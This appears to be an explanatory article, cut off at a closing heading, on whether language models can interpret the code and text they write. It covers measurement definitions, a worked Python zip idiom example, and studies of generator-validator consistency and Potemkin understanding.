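# When language models can write code they cannot interpret

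## What writing and reading code mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text, and much of that text is computer code. Asked to "split this string into groups of three", a current model will usually write code that works, but it may still give a wrong answer when asked what that code returns for a particular string. Researchers who study this compare generation with comprehension. Generation, or writing, is producing code or text that meets a request. Comprehension, or reading, is correctly answering questions about given code or text, such as what it does, returns or means, or whether it is right. "Comprehension" here does not imply consciousness. A generation-comprehension asymmetry is a difference, in either direction, between how well a model writes something and how well it reads the same thing. Programming is the most convenient place to look for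 one because anyone can run a function and see what it returns.

### One network for the prompt and the reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which may be one token but more commonly splits into "learn" and "-ing". Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a reply of $m$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product of these single steps:

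$$\pi(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses the same $\theta$ for the prompt and the reply, so it has no separate reading module. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the model first passes all the prompt's tokens through all its layers in parallel, then produces the reply one token at a time, with another pass through the same layers for each. A model therefore takes in the code it has written so far as it writes more.

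Sharing one set of parameters doesn't guarantee that a model able to write code can also interpret it, because a network with billions of parameters can rely on different ones for different jobs. The formula doesn't require the model to use the same computation to produce a line of code and to work out what that line returns.

### What training rewards

Pre-training starts with random parameters and adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable across a large collection of documents (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). Code appears in this collection as ordinary text. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) objects that this teaches a model what code looks like, while programming also requires understanding what code does when it runs. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) similarly criticizes most code datasets for treating programs as static strings and leaving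 out their execution.

Pre-training does include some practice at reading code, because manuals and forum posts often print a snippet with its output underneath. When the model predicts the tokens of that output, it is predicting what the code returns. Such examples presumably cover common code much better than rare code, which is one reason to suspect that any gap between writing and reading code depends on what the model saw in training.

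Further training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training reinforces the ones that score well. The score can come from a second model fitted to people's preferences, as Zeng and colleagues describe. For code, it can come from unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Rewarding a model for passing these tests trains it to write code. This may also improve its ability to read code, but the model can earn the reward without ever stating what its code returns.

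Many models also learn to write intermediate reasoning, called chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so the written reasoning can serve as working memory. A model can note the value of each variable after each line of code instead of working out the result in one go. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* reports that training a model to predict these intermediate states generally makes its output predictions more accurate, although the method can become impractical or even inaccurate for long programs.

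To help a model read code, reasoning has to come before the answer. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models since surpassed by newer ones, on 399 multiple-choice questions. The questions were about 60 short programs that GPT-3.5 had written and that had passed their tests. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly and GPT-4 88%. GPT-4 almost always gave its answer first and justified it afterwards. In 14 of its 47 wrong answers, the explanation began correctly but then made false claims to support the answer already given. A code-reading score therefore means little unless we know whether the model could reason, and whether it did so before or after answering.

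### Scoring the writing

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the standard test of code writing. It contains 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, and a solution counts as correct only if it passes every test. Chen and colleagues rejected the older method of comparing a program's text with a reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job. In their data, incorrect programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did.

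Their measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one problem, they drew $n$ samples, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ are all failures. For $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, so a problem with 50 passes in 200 samples scores 0.25. The average of these scores over all problems is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. Some researchers instead draw one deterministic sample per problem, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

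OpenAI's Codex scored 28.8% on HumanEval in 2021. By November 2025 the best results were above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). That is real progress in writing code, although a handful of tests can miss a bug, so a later version of the benchmark, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 tests per problem. Even with more tests, pass@1 doesn't measure reading, because the model never has to answer a question about the code.

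### A worked example: grouping by threes

A code idiom is a conventional, compact way of doing a common job in a programming language. Allamanis and Sutton (2014), in *Mining Idioms from Source Code*, define it as a fragment of syntax that recurs across projects and has a single semantic role. Idioms are often opaque to people who have not met them, and this Python one is notorious:

`zip(*[iter(s)]*3)`

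It cuts a sequence `s` into groups of three. If `s` is `'abcdefg'`, the result is `('a','b','c')` and `('d','e','f')`, and the `g` disappears.

`iter(s)` creates an iterator, an object that supplies the items of `s` one after another and keeps track of its position. The `*3` makes a list that contains this iterator three times. *Python Idioms?* (D'Aprano, 2015) explains that multiplying a list does not copy its items, so all three entries refer to the same object. The first asterisk then passes the three entries to `zip` as separate arguments. `zip` builds each group by taking one item from each argument, left to right. Because the arguments are all the same iterator, the first group takes `a`, `b` and `c`, and the second takes `d`, `e` and `f`. On the third round, `zip` takes `g`, finds no more items and stops, discarding the incomplete group.

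Without `iter`, the code looks almost the same but behaves differently. In `zip(*[s]*3)` each argument is the string itself, so `zip` goes through it with three independent iterators and produces `('a','a','a')`, `('b','b','b')` and so on up to `g`.

People write this idiom without understanding it. Bucher (2020) cited it in *PEP 618*, a proposal to change `zip`, as a trick popular with "users who lack a complete understanding of how the code works". McCarthy (2015) had warned the maintainers of Python's documentation about this in *idiom for clustering a data series into n-length groups*. A language model could also write the idiom without understanding it. If requests to split data into threes often precede this string of symbols in the training text, the model only needs to give each successive symbol a high probability. The code would run and pass its tests whether or not anything inside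 the model corresponded to a shared iterator.

Five kinds of question can test for the difference. The wrong answers described for each are hypothetical and illustrate how the tests work.

*Explain the code.* A model might answer that the expression lines up three copies of the string, but the word "copies" is wrong. Even a correct explanation might not show that the model can interpret the code, because it could have memorised the explanation along with the code. McCarthy remarked that he only seemed to come across the idiom when people were explaining how it worked. Two months later, Hettinger (2015), in *Explain the zip() example for clustering a data series into n-length groups*, added an explanation to the official documentation.

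*Predict the output.* Given `'abcdefg'`, a model that overlooks the shared iterator will answer `('a','a','a')`, `('b','b','b')` and so on. One that knows what the idiom is for but not how it works may add a final `('g',)`. D'Aprano's learner made the first mistake with the two-item version, expecting the numbers 1 to 8 to give (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) where Python gives (1,2), (3,4), (5,6), (7,8).

A model can be asked to *find an input for a given output*. If the output is `('a','a','a')` followed by `('b','b','b')`, the string `'aaabbb'` works, and so does `'aaabbbc'`, because the code drops the extra letter. A model that misunderstands the iterator would offer `'ab'`, which produces nothing because the letters run out before the first group is complete. Several answers are right, but any answer is easy to check by running the code on it.

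*Judge whether the code is correct.* The idiom is right if the request is to form complete groups and ignore the remainder, but wrong if every character must be kept. One HumanEval problem rotates the letters within each group of three and leaves a shorter last group as it is, so `'abcdefg'` should become `'bcaefdg'`. A solution built on the idiom would lose the `g` but pass any test whose input length is a multiple of three. A model that used the idiom out of habit might also approve it out of habit. People miss errors too. Bucher's printed example of the idiom has a stray comma after the input, which makes that input a single item, so the code returns an empty list.

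*Judge whether two versions are equivalent.* Setting `it = iter(s)` and writing `zip(it, it, it)` does the same job as the original, and one contributor to the *Python Idioms?* thread thought it clearer. Slicing the string into every third letter, from three starting points, also gives the same groups. But Maier (2015) pointed out in the same thread that the idiom works on anything a program can step through, and slicing does not. Python's *Built-in functions* page now recommends a form with `strict=True` added, which gives the same result as the original on `'abcdef'` but raises an error on `'abcdefg'`. The version without `iter` is equivalent only when `s` is already an iterator. A model that relied on surface resemblance would misjudge several of these pairs, calling some equivalent versions different and some different versions equivalent.

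A model could pass some of these tests and fail others, so whether it can read code rarely has a yes-or-no answer. For the same reason, the gap between writing and reading code takes some care to measure fairly.

### Why the gap surprises people

*Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) reports research suggesting that beginners tend to learn to trace and explain code before they can write comparable code. A teacher who sees a working program therefore has some reason to think its author understands it. But in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021), about a third of students struggled to explain small programs they had just submitted. Even so, people expect an expert who writes fluent code to be able to say what it returns. The Generative AI Paradox, the hypothesis that models can be better at producing things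 than at understanding them, is named for its reversal of this human pattern.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this sort of skill "competence without comprehension". In his 2012 essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, he credited the idea to both Darwin and Turing. Natural selection and computing machinery each produce capable behaviour from parts that understand nothing. In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) applies the phrase to generated code and argues that a model can return a working program without knowing in any meaningful sense why the program works, because the model relies solely on statistical prediction.

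That seems a fair description of how a model could write the `zip` idiom, but it doesn't show that models cannot read code. A model that correctly predicts the output of an unfamiliar program is also doing next-token prediction, so we cannot tell from the mechanism alone which questions a model will get wrong. One wrong answer doesn't show that an ability is missing, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A model may fail a test because it cannot reply in the required format, yet still assign the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

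## How a gap between writing and reading can be measured

Suppose a model writes correct code for 90 of 100 problems and correctly answers a question about a reference solution for 70 of them. Whether the model has a gap between writing and reading, and how large that gap is, depends on the definition. Researchers have used at least three definitions, and a model can show a gap under one but not under another.

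### Three definitions

The simplest measure is the difference between the two accuracies, here 20 percentage points. It shows which ability is stronger on average, provided that the two scores are on the same scale. To meet that condition, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled several answers to each question from a model, scored one at random as the model's writing, and asked the same model to pick the best of the set. Both scores come from the same candidates, so they have the same maximum and minimum. However, a model that picked at random would, on average, score as well at judging as at writing. A difference of zero in this test therefore means that the model's judgement added nothing, rather than that the model judges as well as it writes.

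Averages also don't show whether a model misreads the items that it writes correctly. Measuring that requires a conditional failure rate, which is the share of correctly written items that the model then misreads. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured a rate of this kind for concepts instead of code by counting how often a model misapplied concepts it had defined correctly. Where guessing would succeed half the time, they doubled the rate, so that 1 means no better than chance. Their average of 0.55 for recognising examples of a concept therefore corresponds to errors on a little over a quarter of the questions.

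In the 100-item example, the two accuracies don't determine this rate. The model misread 30 items and failed to write 10. Of the 90 items it wrote correctly, it misread 20 if the 30 misread items include all 10 that it failed to write, and 30 if they include none of them.

| Items out of 100 | Failures coincide | Failures unrelated | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote and read correctly | 70 | 63 | 60 |
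| Wrote correctly, misread | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| Wrote wrongly, read correctly | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Wrote wrongly, misread | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Share misread of the 90 written correctly | 22% | 30% | 33% |

The difference in accuracy is 20 points in every column. In general, if $w$ is the share of items a model writes correctly and $r$ the share it reads correctly, the conditional failure rate $f$ can lie anywhere in the range

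$$\frac{\max(0,\;w-r)}{w}\;\le\; f\;\le\;\frac{\min(w,\;1-r)}{w}$$

If a model's writing and reading accuracies are both 80%, the difference is zero, yet the model may misread up to a quarter of what it writes correctly. Finding the actual share requires recording both results for each item. Such a record also allows a proper significance test. Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which excludes the items where both results agree and tests whether the two kinds of disagreement are equally common.

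However, one attempt per item isn't enough. A model with a 90% chance of writing any item correctly and, independently, a 70% chance of reading it correctly would tend to produce the middle column of the table. That column has 27 items in the "wrote correctly, misread" row, but the model would have no particular trouble with those 27. Repeated attempts at each item would show this.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023) uses people as the yardstick. Let $g$ be performance at generating responses to a task $t$, and $u$ performance at tests of understanding them. The hypothesis holds for the task if

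$$g(\text{human},t)=g(\text{model},t)\;\Longrightarrow\;u(\text{human},t)-u(\text{model},t)>\varepsilon$$

The hypothesis is that people who write as well as the model read better than it does, by more than a margin $\varepsilon$. West and colleagues require only that the margin be reasonably large. By this definition, a model can read better than it writes and still have a gap. For example, if a model scores 90% at writing and 92% at reading, while people who score 90% at writing score 99% at reading, the hypothesis holds for any margin below seven points.

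The human-relative definition depends on an accurate human baseline, but West and colleagues did not measure one for questions about a model's own text. They assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about text they had written themselves. That looks doubtful for code, given the students who struggled to explain their own programs. The definition suits the claim that models are unlike people, but the conditional failure rate is more useful for deciding whether to trust a model to check its own code.

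### Why the two scores may not be comparable

A model will hardly ever write a working program by luck, but it can get half of all yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The usual correction is to subtract the chance score and divide by the difference between a perfect score and chance, which turns 70% on yes-or-no questions into 40%. If the reading questions in the example were yes-or-no, the gap would be 50 points instead of 20. Even this correction may be too small. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, where chance is 10%. Models don't necessarily use such shortcuts when they can see the question, but a multiple-choice test is likely to overstate how well they read.

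Open-ended questions largely remove the guessing, but writing and reading tasks also differ in how many answers are correct. Chandak and colleagues describe marking as a check on whether a response belongs to the set of correct answers. That set is enormous for a request to write code, since any program that behaves as asked is correct, but a question about what a program returns usually has only one correct answer. A model that cannot make one method work can therefore write the program another way, but it has no such alternative when asked for the output.

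The writer also gets to choose the code, while the reader has to take what it is given. Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, makes this argument about formal grammars, the sets of rules that define languages. Producing some valid string is trivial because any complete sequence of rule applications will do, whereas a parser has to work out the structure of the particular string it is given. Peyrichou adds that tight requirements on the output can make producing it as hard as parsing, or harder, so the writer's advantage depends on having room to choose.

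Models often seem to choose simple code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 functions from open-source projects with versions that models wrote from the same descriptions. The models' versions had roughly half as many lines and half as much branching. But in *code_transformed* (2025), every model wrote more complex Python than people did, though most wrote simpler C and C++.

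How much complexity hurts reading is also unsettled. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, asked two older models to predict the outputs of 300 Python functions. The better one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, got 93.5% right on the simplest functions and 52.8% on the most complex. Neither model could reason before answering, and two thirds of the complex functions but none of the simple ones came from LeetCode, so something other than complexity may explain part of the drop. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the code's size and structure only weakly predicted which questions a model would get right, scoring 0.63 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that writes simple code but has to read complicated code will probably look worse at reading than it is, but complexity metrics can't be used to calculate by how much.

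Predicting an output can also require a lot of calculation. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) gave models the same source code with two different inputs, chosen so that one made the program run longer. In one case, a loop runs five times with one input and 1,002 times with the other. The accuracy of the strongest model setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, fell from 93.0% on the shorter runs to 77.0% on the longer ones. Across all settings there were 2,397 matched pairs in Python. In 528 of them the model was right on the shorter run and wrong on the longer one, and in 147 the reverse was true, a net loss of about 16 percentage points.

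Each pair used the same code, so a model that could interpret it for one input could presumably interpret it for the other. But besides lengthening the calculation, longer inputs can send the program down different branches and produce longer answers, and the benchmark cannot separate these effects. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) likewise found that accuracy generally fell as a run passed through more decisions, but not for Gemini 3 Pro. Long runs therefore seem to reduce accuracy more for some models than for others, which makes it risky to compare their gaps between writing and reading using output prediction alone.

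Changing how a prompt frames a text can change a model's predictions even when the text stays the same. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had a model write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then measured the probability it gave to each token of the same poems after other prompts. Rewording the request to write a poem moved these probabilities by 0.010 on average, while replacing it with a request to rate the poem moved them by 0.034. With more prompts, the ratio between the two shifts fell to about 1.8, but the difference appeared in all five models they tested. These results don't show that a model reads worse than it writes, because nobody scored the poems or the ratings.

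The measured gap also depends on how answers are scored and how much the model can reason. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues marked a correct output wrong if the model added an explanation, so their test measured instruction-following as well as reading. On the benchmark with paired inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% over all tasks with high reasoning effort but 25.2% with minimal reasoning. A study that let a model reason while writing code but not while reading it could find a very large gap for that reason alone.

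Finally, the model may have seen the answers in training. West and colleagues expected such contamination to affect their writing and multiple-choice tests about equally, but that assumption seems less safe for code. The training text may contain many full copies of a popular problem's solution but not the solution's output for a newly invented input. Memorisation would then raise the writing score but not the reading score, though a memorised explanation would raise the reading score.

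### When one score guarantees the other

Careful design can reduce all of these problems, but *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) describes tests that careful design alone cannot fix. Brain injuries can destroy reading and spare writing, a condition called pure alexia, or do the reverse. Saldaña Ulloa wanted to find out whether the two abilities can also be separated in language models, using small models that had only been pre-trained (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia). Every attempt to test the models' behaviour failed, and Saldaña Ulloa withdraws the results in the paper and explains why.

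In the simplest test, reading meant giving the right token, $F$, a higher probability than one rival, $F'$. Writing meant producing $F$ under greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token in the vocabulary $V$. For the same prompt $x$, and leaving ties aside,

$$F=\arg\max_{v\in V}\,p(v\mid x)\;\Longrightarrow\;p(F\mid x)>p(F'\mid x)$$

Suppose a model is given the start of the `zip` idiom, `zip(*[`, and that `iter` and `list` are single tokens. The model passes the writing test if greedy decoding produces `iter`, and the reading test if it gives `iter` a higher probability than `list`. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so any model that passes the writing test also passes the reading test, and the "writes but cannot read" cell is empty however poorly the model handles iterators. A model can still pass the reading test and fail the writing test,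 because `iter` can be more probable than `list` but less probable than a third token. A test like this can therefore only show that reading is as good as writing or better.

When an answer has two or more tokens, greedy decoding may not produce the answer the model ranks highest. Suppose it picks a first token with probability 0.5 and a second with probability 0.3, so the whole answer has probability 0.15. Another answer that starts with a 0.4 token and continues with a 0.9 token has probability 0.36, so the model ranks it higher but doesn't write it. Saldaña Ulloa could make little use of this difference, because a fair ranking also needed answers of equal length, and only one item in a purpose-built pool of 50 had multi-token answers of equal length. In the original items, the reading and writing scores also came from different sets, so the table of joint results held no information beyond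 the two averages, much as in the 100-item example before the items are paired.

Saldaña Ulloa then tried ablation, an equivalent of brain injury in which one component of the network is disabled at a time. If disabling a component damaged reading much more than writing, that component would presumably matter more for reading. Comparing the two kinds of damage requires a common scale, but a few ablations did enormous damage. In GPT-2, the worst damage to writing was more than a hundred times the median. With such extreme values, ordinary rescaling left one kind of damage varying far more than the other, so the difference between them mostly tracked whichever varied more. Three successive indices of "selective" damage had correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 with their own writing term, which meant they were measuring how badly each ablation broke the model.

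Replacing the damage scores with ranks removed that problem, but a difference between ranks cannot exceed 1. With several hundred components to search through, chance alone produced differences as high as 0.96, so even the largest real effect could barely exceed chance.

Pooling all the components avoided the search, and damage to reading and damage to writing did rise and fall together. But the two scores shared a term. Let $a$ be the log-probability of the right answer, $b$ that of the rival and $c$ that of the model's most probable token. The scores were

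$$\text{reading}=a-b,\qquad \text{writing}=a-c$$

If an ablation lowers $a$ by 2 and leaves $b$ and $c$ alone, both scores fall by 2. The scores then appear to be linked, even though only one answer became less likely. Changes in $a$ explained 96% of the variance in writing damage and 57% of the variance in reading damage. The original correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.48. Removing the shared term $a$ algebraically left a correlation of 0.13, and removing it by regression left none distinguishable from chance. This doesn't prove that reading and writing are separate in these models, since removing $a$ may also have removed a real connection.

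Saldaña Ulloa also compared the internal states of the two networks in models that have one for input (the encoder) and another for output (the decoder). This comparison failed as well, because the architecture largely determines the result and shuffling the words of each sentence barely changed the measured separation.

In one comparison of the models' internals that held up, Saldaña Ulloa measured how similar the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors is to the matrix that turns vectors into scores for output tokens. Six Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35 on an index where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, so the two matrices are related but far from identical. However, they only encode tokens at the two ends of the network, so comparing them cannot show whether a model uses the same computation to write a program and to read it.

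Saldaña Ulloa concludes that no pair of scores taken from a model's output can isolate reading from writing, but leaves open whether longer answers, marked against a reference, could do better. There is good reason to think they can for code, because a program is many tokens long and greedy decoding need not produce the program that is most probable overall under the model. The argument applies even less to questions about what code does. The proof needs both scores to come from the same probability distribution, but these questions have a different prompt and a different answer, so their scores come from a different distribution. A model that writes `zip(*[iter(s)]*3)` after one prompt could assign a higher probability to either `('a','b','c')` or `('a','a','a')` after another prompt that asks what the code returns. If researchers mark both answers by running code, the scores don't share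 a log-probability either. A model may still succeed or fail at both tasks together, but that would be a finding about the model.

### What a fair paired test needs

A test of the gap between writing and reading might use problems published after the model's training ended. The model writes a solution to each problem, and thorough unit tests check whether it works. In a separate session, the same model answers questions about its own solution, if it works, and about a working program of similar length and branching written by someone else. Scoring the two separately shows whether the model has trouble reading code in general or only code it did not write. *ReMind* (2025) reports reading scores by the origin of the code in this way.

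The reading questions should be open-ended and use short, fresh inputs, so that neither guessing nor long calculation decides the result. A program should count as read only if the model correctly predicts the result of every test, just as it counts as written only if it passes every test. Both tasks should give the model the same limit on reasoning, several attempts, and more than one wording of the prompt. Researchers should count answers in the wrong format separately. A useful control would present the same calculation as steps in plain English. A model that also fails the control has trouble with the calculation itself, whether or not it can read code.

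The results should include all four counts from the table above, so that readers can calculate the difference in accuracy and the conditional failure rate. A claim that the model falls short of people also requires data from people who do both tasks and match the model at writing.

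## Asking models about their own text and concepts

The best-known evidence that models write better than they read comes from ordinary language, not code. *The Generative AI Paradox* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023. Its scores are out of date, but later researchers still use versions of its two tests. In the selective test, the model does the same task twice, once by writing an answer and once by choosing one from a list. In the interrogative test, it writes a passage and then answers questions about that passage.

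### Picking an answer and writing one

The selective tests used 13 language datasets, which covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. West and colleagues had crowdworkers mark both the models' written answers and the datasets' reference answers, which people had written. The crowdworkers also took the multiple-choice versions of the tests. Under the hypothesis, a model would write at least as well as people but choose the correct option less often. At least one of the two models fitted this pattern on 10 datasets, and both did on 7.

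GPT-4 picked the correct summary of an article every time when the wrong options summarized unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate on the subtly wrong options. GPT-4's accuracy fell much less on a dialogue dataset tested the same way.

GPT-4 may have read the articles better than the 19% suggests. West and colleagues made the subtle wrong options by swapping up to two names or other details in an article and having GPT-4 summarise the altered version. To answer correctly, GPT-4 therefore had to choose a person's summary over its own. In a separate comparison, crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, partly for their length and style. If GPT-4 had similar preferences, it could have picked the wrong summary for its style. Wrong options from another writer would have helped to distinguish this preference from poor reading.

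The interrogative tests reversed the tasks. For example, GPT-4 might receive a summary, write an article to match it, and then pick the summary that best fitted the article. Both models often made errors on passages that people had checked. People answered the same questions more accurately, but nobody tested them on passages they had written themselves.

West and colleagues also questioned GPT-4 by hand about its own stories, and some of their marking is debatable. In one story, three friends build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and one of them, Bob, then sketches the design they use. Asked how many times Bob sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentions it once. West and colleagues count this as an error because of the earlier years of sketching, but the answer seems defensible. They also marked GPT-4 wrong for saying that the plumbing came after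 the walls, reasoning that builders usually install it before. The story doesn't give the order, so that question tests knowledge of building more than reading.

The gap often reversed when the writing had to meet strict rules, with GPT-4 better at checking whether its text obeyed the rules than at obeying them. One request was for a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. This fits Peyrichou's argument that a writer's advantage depends on having room to choose. A request for code usually falls between strict rules and free choice, because it specifies what the program must do but not how.

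### Agreeing with one's own answer

Asking a model to judge its own answer avoids the need for a human baseline, and even for a list of correct answers. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, give the example of ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". They measured generator-validator consistency, which is how often a model, asked to judge its own answer, agrees with it. Each measurement has four components:

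- the generator query ("what is 7+8?")
- the generator response ("15")
- the validator query, which asks whether 15 is correct
- the validator response

Simply counting approvals has an obvious flaw, which is that a model that approves everything gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues repaired this in two ways. For some tasks, they asked at random for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one. Let $r$ be 1 if they asked for a right answer and $-1$ if they asked for a wrong one, and let $v$ be 1 if the model judges the answer correct and $-1$ if it doesn't. The pair is consistent if the two match:

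$$c=\mathbb{1}[r=v]$$

A model that always approves now scores about 50%. For other tasks, the model had to choose between two texts in random order, such as a sentence and the model's funnier version of it. A model that always chooses option A also scores about 50%.

The six tasks were arithmetic, number puzzles, trivia, harmless replies to harmful questions, staying true to a persona under a conflicting instruction, and rewriting sentences in a given style. GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time, GPT-4 75.8%, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, 59.9%. The GPT averages leave out the harmful questions because those models always gave the same stock reply to them. GPT-4 scored above 94% on trivia and style but only 62% on the number puzzles and 52% on the persona task, close to chance.

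These scores don't show which ability failed. In one puzzle, the model has to change one number in $4\times19+3\times11=109$ to bring the total to 52. Suppose it changes the 19 to 7, which gives 61, and then judges that its answer is wrong. The model is inconsistent, but it read the sum correctly and made its mistake when writing the answer.

To find the direction of the gap, we need separate accuracies, which Li and colleagues report for Alpaca-30B. The last column below corrects for guessing, as described earlier.

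| Task | Writing | Judging | Judging, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67% | 74% | 49% |
| Number puzzles | 44% | 97% | 94% |
| Persona | 42% | 82% | 63% |
| Trivia | 66% | 65% | 31% |
| Style | 89% | 75% | 51% |
| Harmful questions | 75% | 86% | 71% |

Alpaca-30B looks better at judging on four of the six tasks before the correction, but only on the number puzzles and the persona task after it. GPT-4 marked the writing on the persona, style and harmful-question tasks, so those comparisons also depend on how well it marks.

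Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B to be more consistent. They collected its answers and judgements, kept only the pairs that agreed, and fine-tuned the model on both halves of each pair. They repeated this for three rounds and never gave the model the correct answers. Consistency rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. The starting figure is higher than 59.9% because the model could now reason before answering on the arithmetic and puzzle tasks. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left consistency at 63.4%. The gain from one domain also carried over to others. For example, consistency on writing styles absent from the training data rose from 66% to 87%.

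Accuracy improved less than consistency. Averaged over the six tasks, writing accuracy rose from 64% to 74% and judging accuracy from 80% to 88%. Agreement can help accuracy because answers that the model both gives and endorses are more often right. But on trivia, consistency rose from 80% to 96% while writing accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. The trained model endorsed nearly all its trivia answers, although about a third didn't match the reference answer. Any later training that rewards agreement without checking the answers carries the same risk.

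### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could explain concepts but often couldn't use them. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether an example fitted a concept, write a new example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked afterwards, GPT-4o replied that the word didn't rhyme.

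Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly just façades. The idea rests on how exams work for people. A few good questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let $f$ be an interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that labels each possible use $x$ as valid or invalid, and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if any human interpretation that gets all of $S$ right is right everywhere. (The full definition also requires $S$ to be as small as possible.) A model has Potemkin understanding if

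$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in S,\quad\text{but}\quad f\neq f^*$$

The experiment used the definition as the keystone. The Potemkin rate is the conditional failure rate described earlier, but Mancoridis and colleagues double it for yes-or-no questions. It averaged 0.40 for writing examples, 0.40 for editing them and 0.55 for recognising them. The rate for recognising examples is higher only because it was doubled.

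The model wrote correct definitions but failed at other writing tasks and some reading tasks, so the gap is not simply between writing and reading. This is almost the reverse of a programmer who uses an idiom without being able to explain it. For the `zip` idiom, the equivalent would be a model that correctly explains the shared iterator and then predicts `('a','a','a')` as the first group.

Some of the failures may have little to do with the concepts, because the writing tasks came with extra constraints. A game theory prompt could require a payoff table in which every number was different, or an equilibrium with particular probabilities. A model could know what an equilibrium is and still get the numbers wrong. Averaged over the seven models, the Potemkin rate for writing was about 0.71 in game theory but 0.16 for psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory item,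 but each had at most nine, since each model wrote one example per concept.

In the recognition test, the Potemkin rate was highest for psychological biases, at about 0.69. The correct label there was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so a model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist was marked wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't give people the same tests, so it is hard to say how much of the Potemkin rate is specific to models.

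In a test of self-consistency, nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, then judged them in a separate query. On average, they disagreed with their own earlier output about 11% of the time, ranging from about 32% for GPT-4o to 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for o3-mini. (The paper's scores are doubled, so these rates are half of them.) DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks, so it applied some concepts consistently but wrongly.

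o3-mini did much worse on another self-test, in which models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, made subtly wrong versions of the answers, and graded both versions. o3-mini's grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time. It may have missed the errors it planted or failed to plant them properly. A model's score on one self-test is evidently a poor guide to how it will do on another.

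### Agreement in newer models

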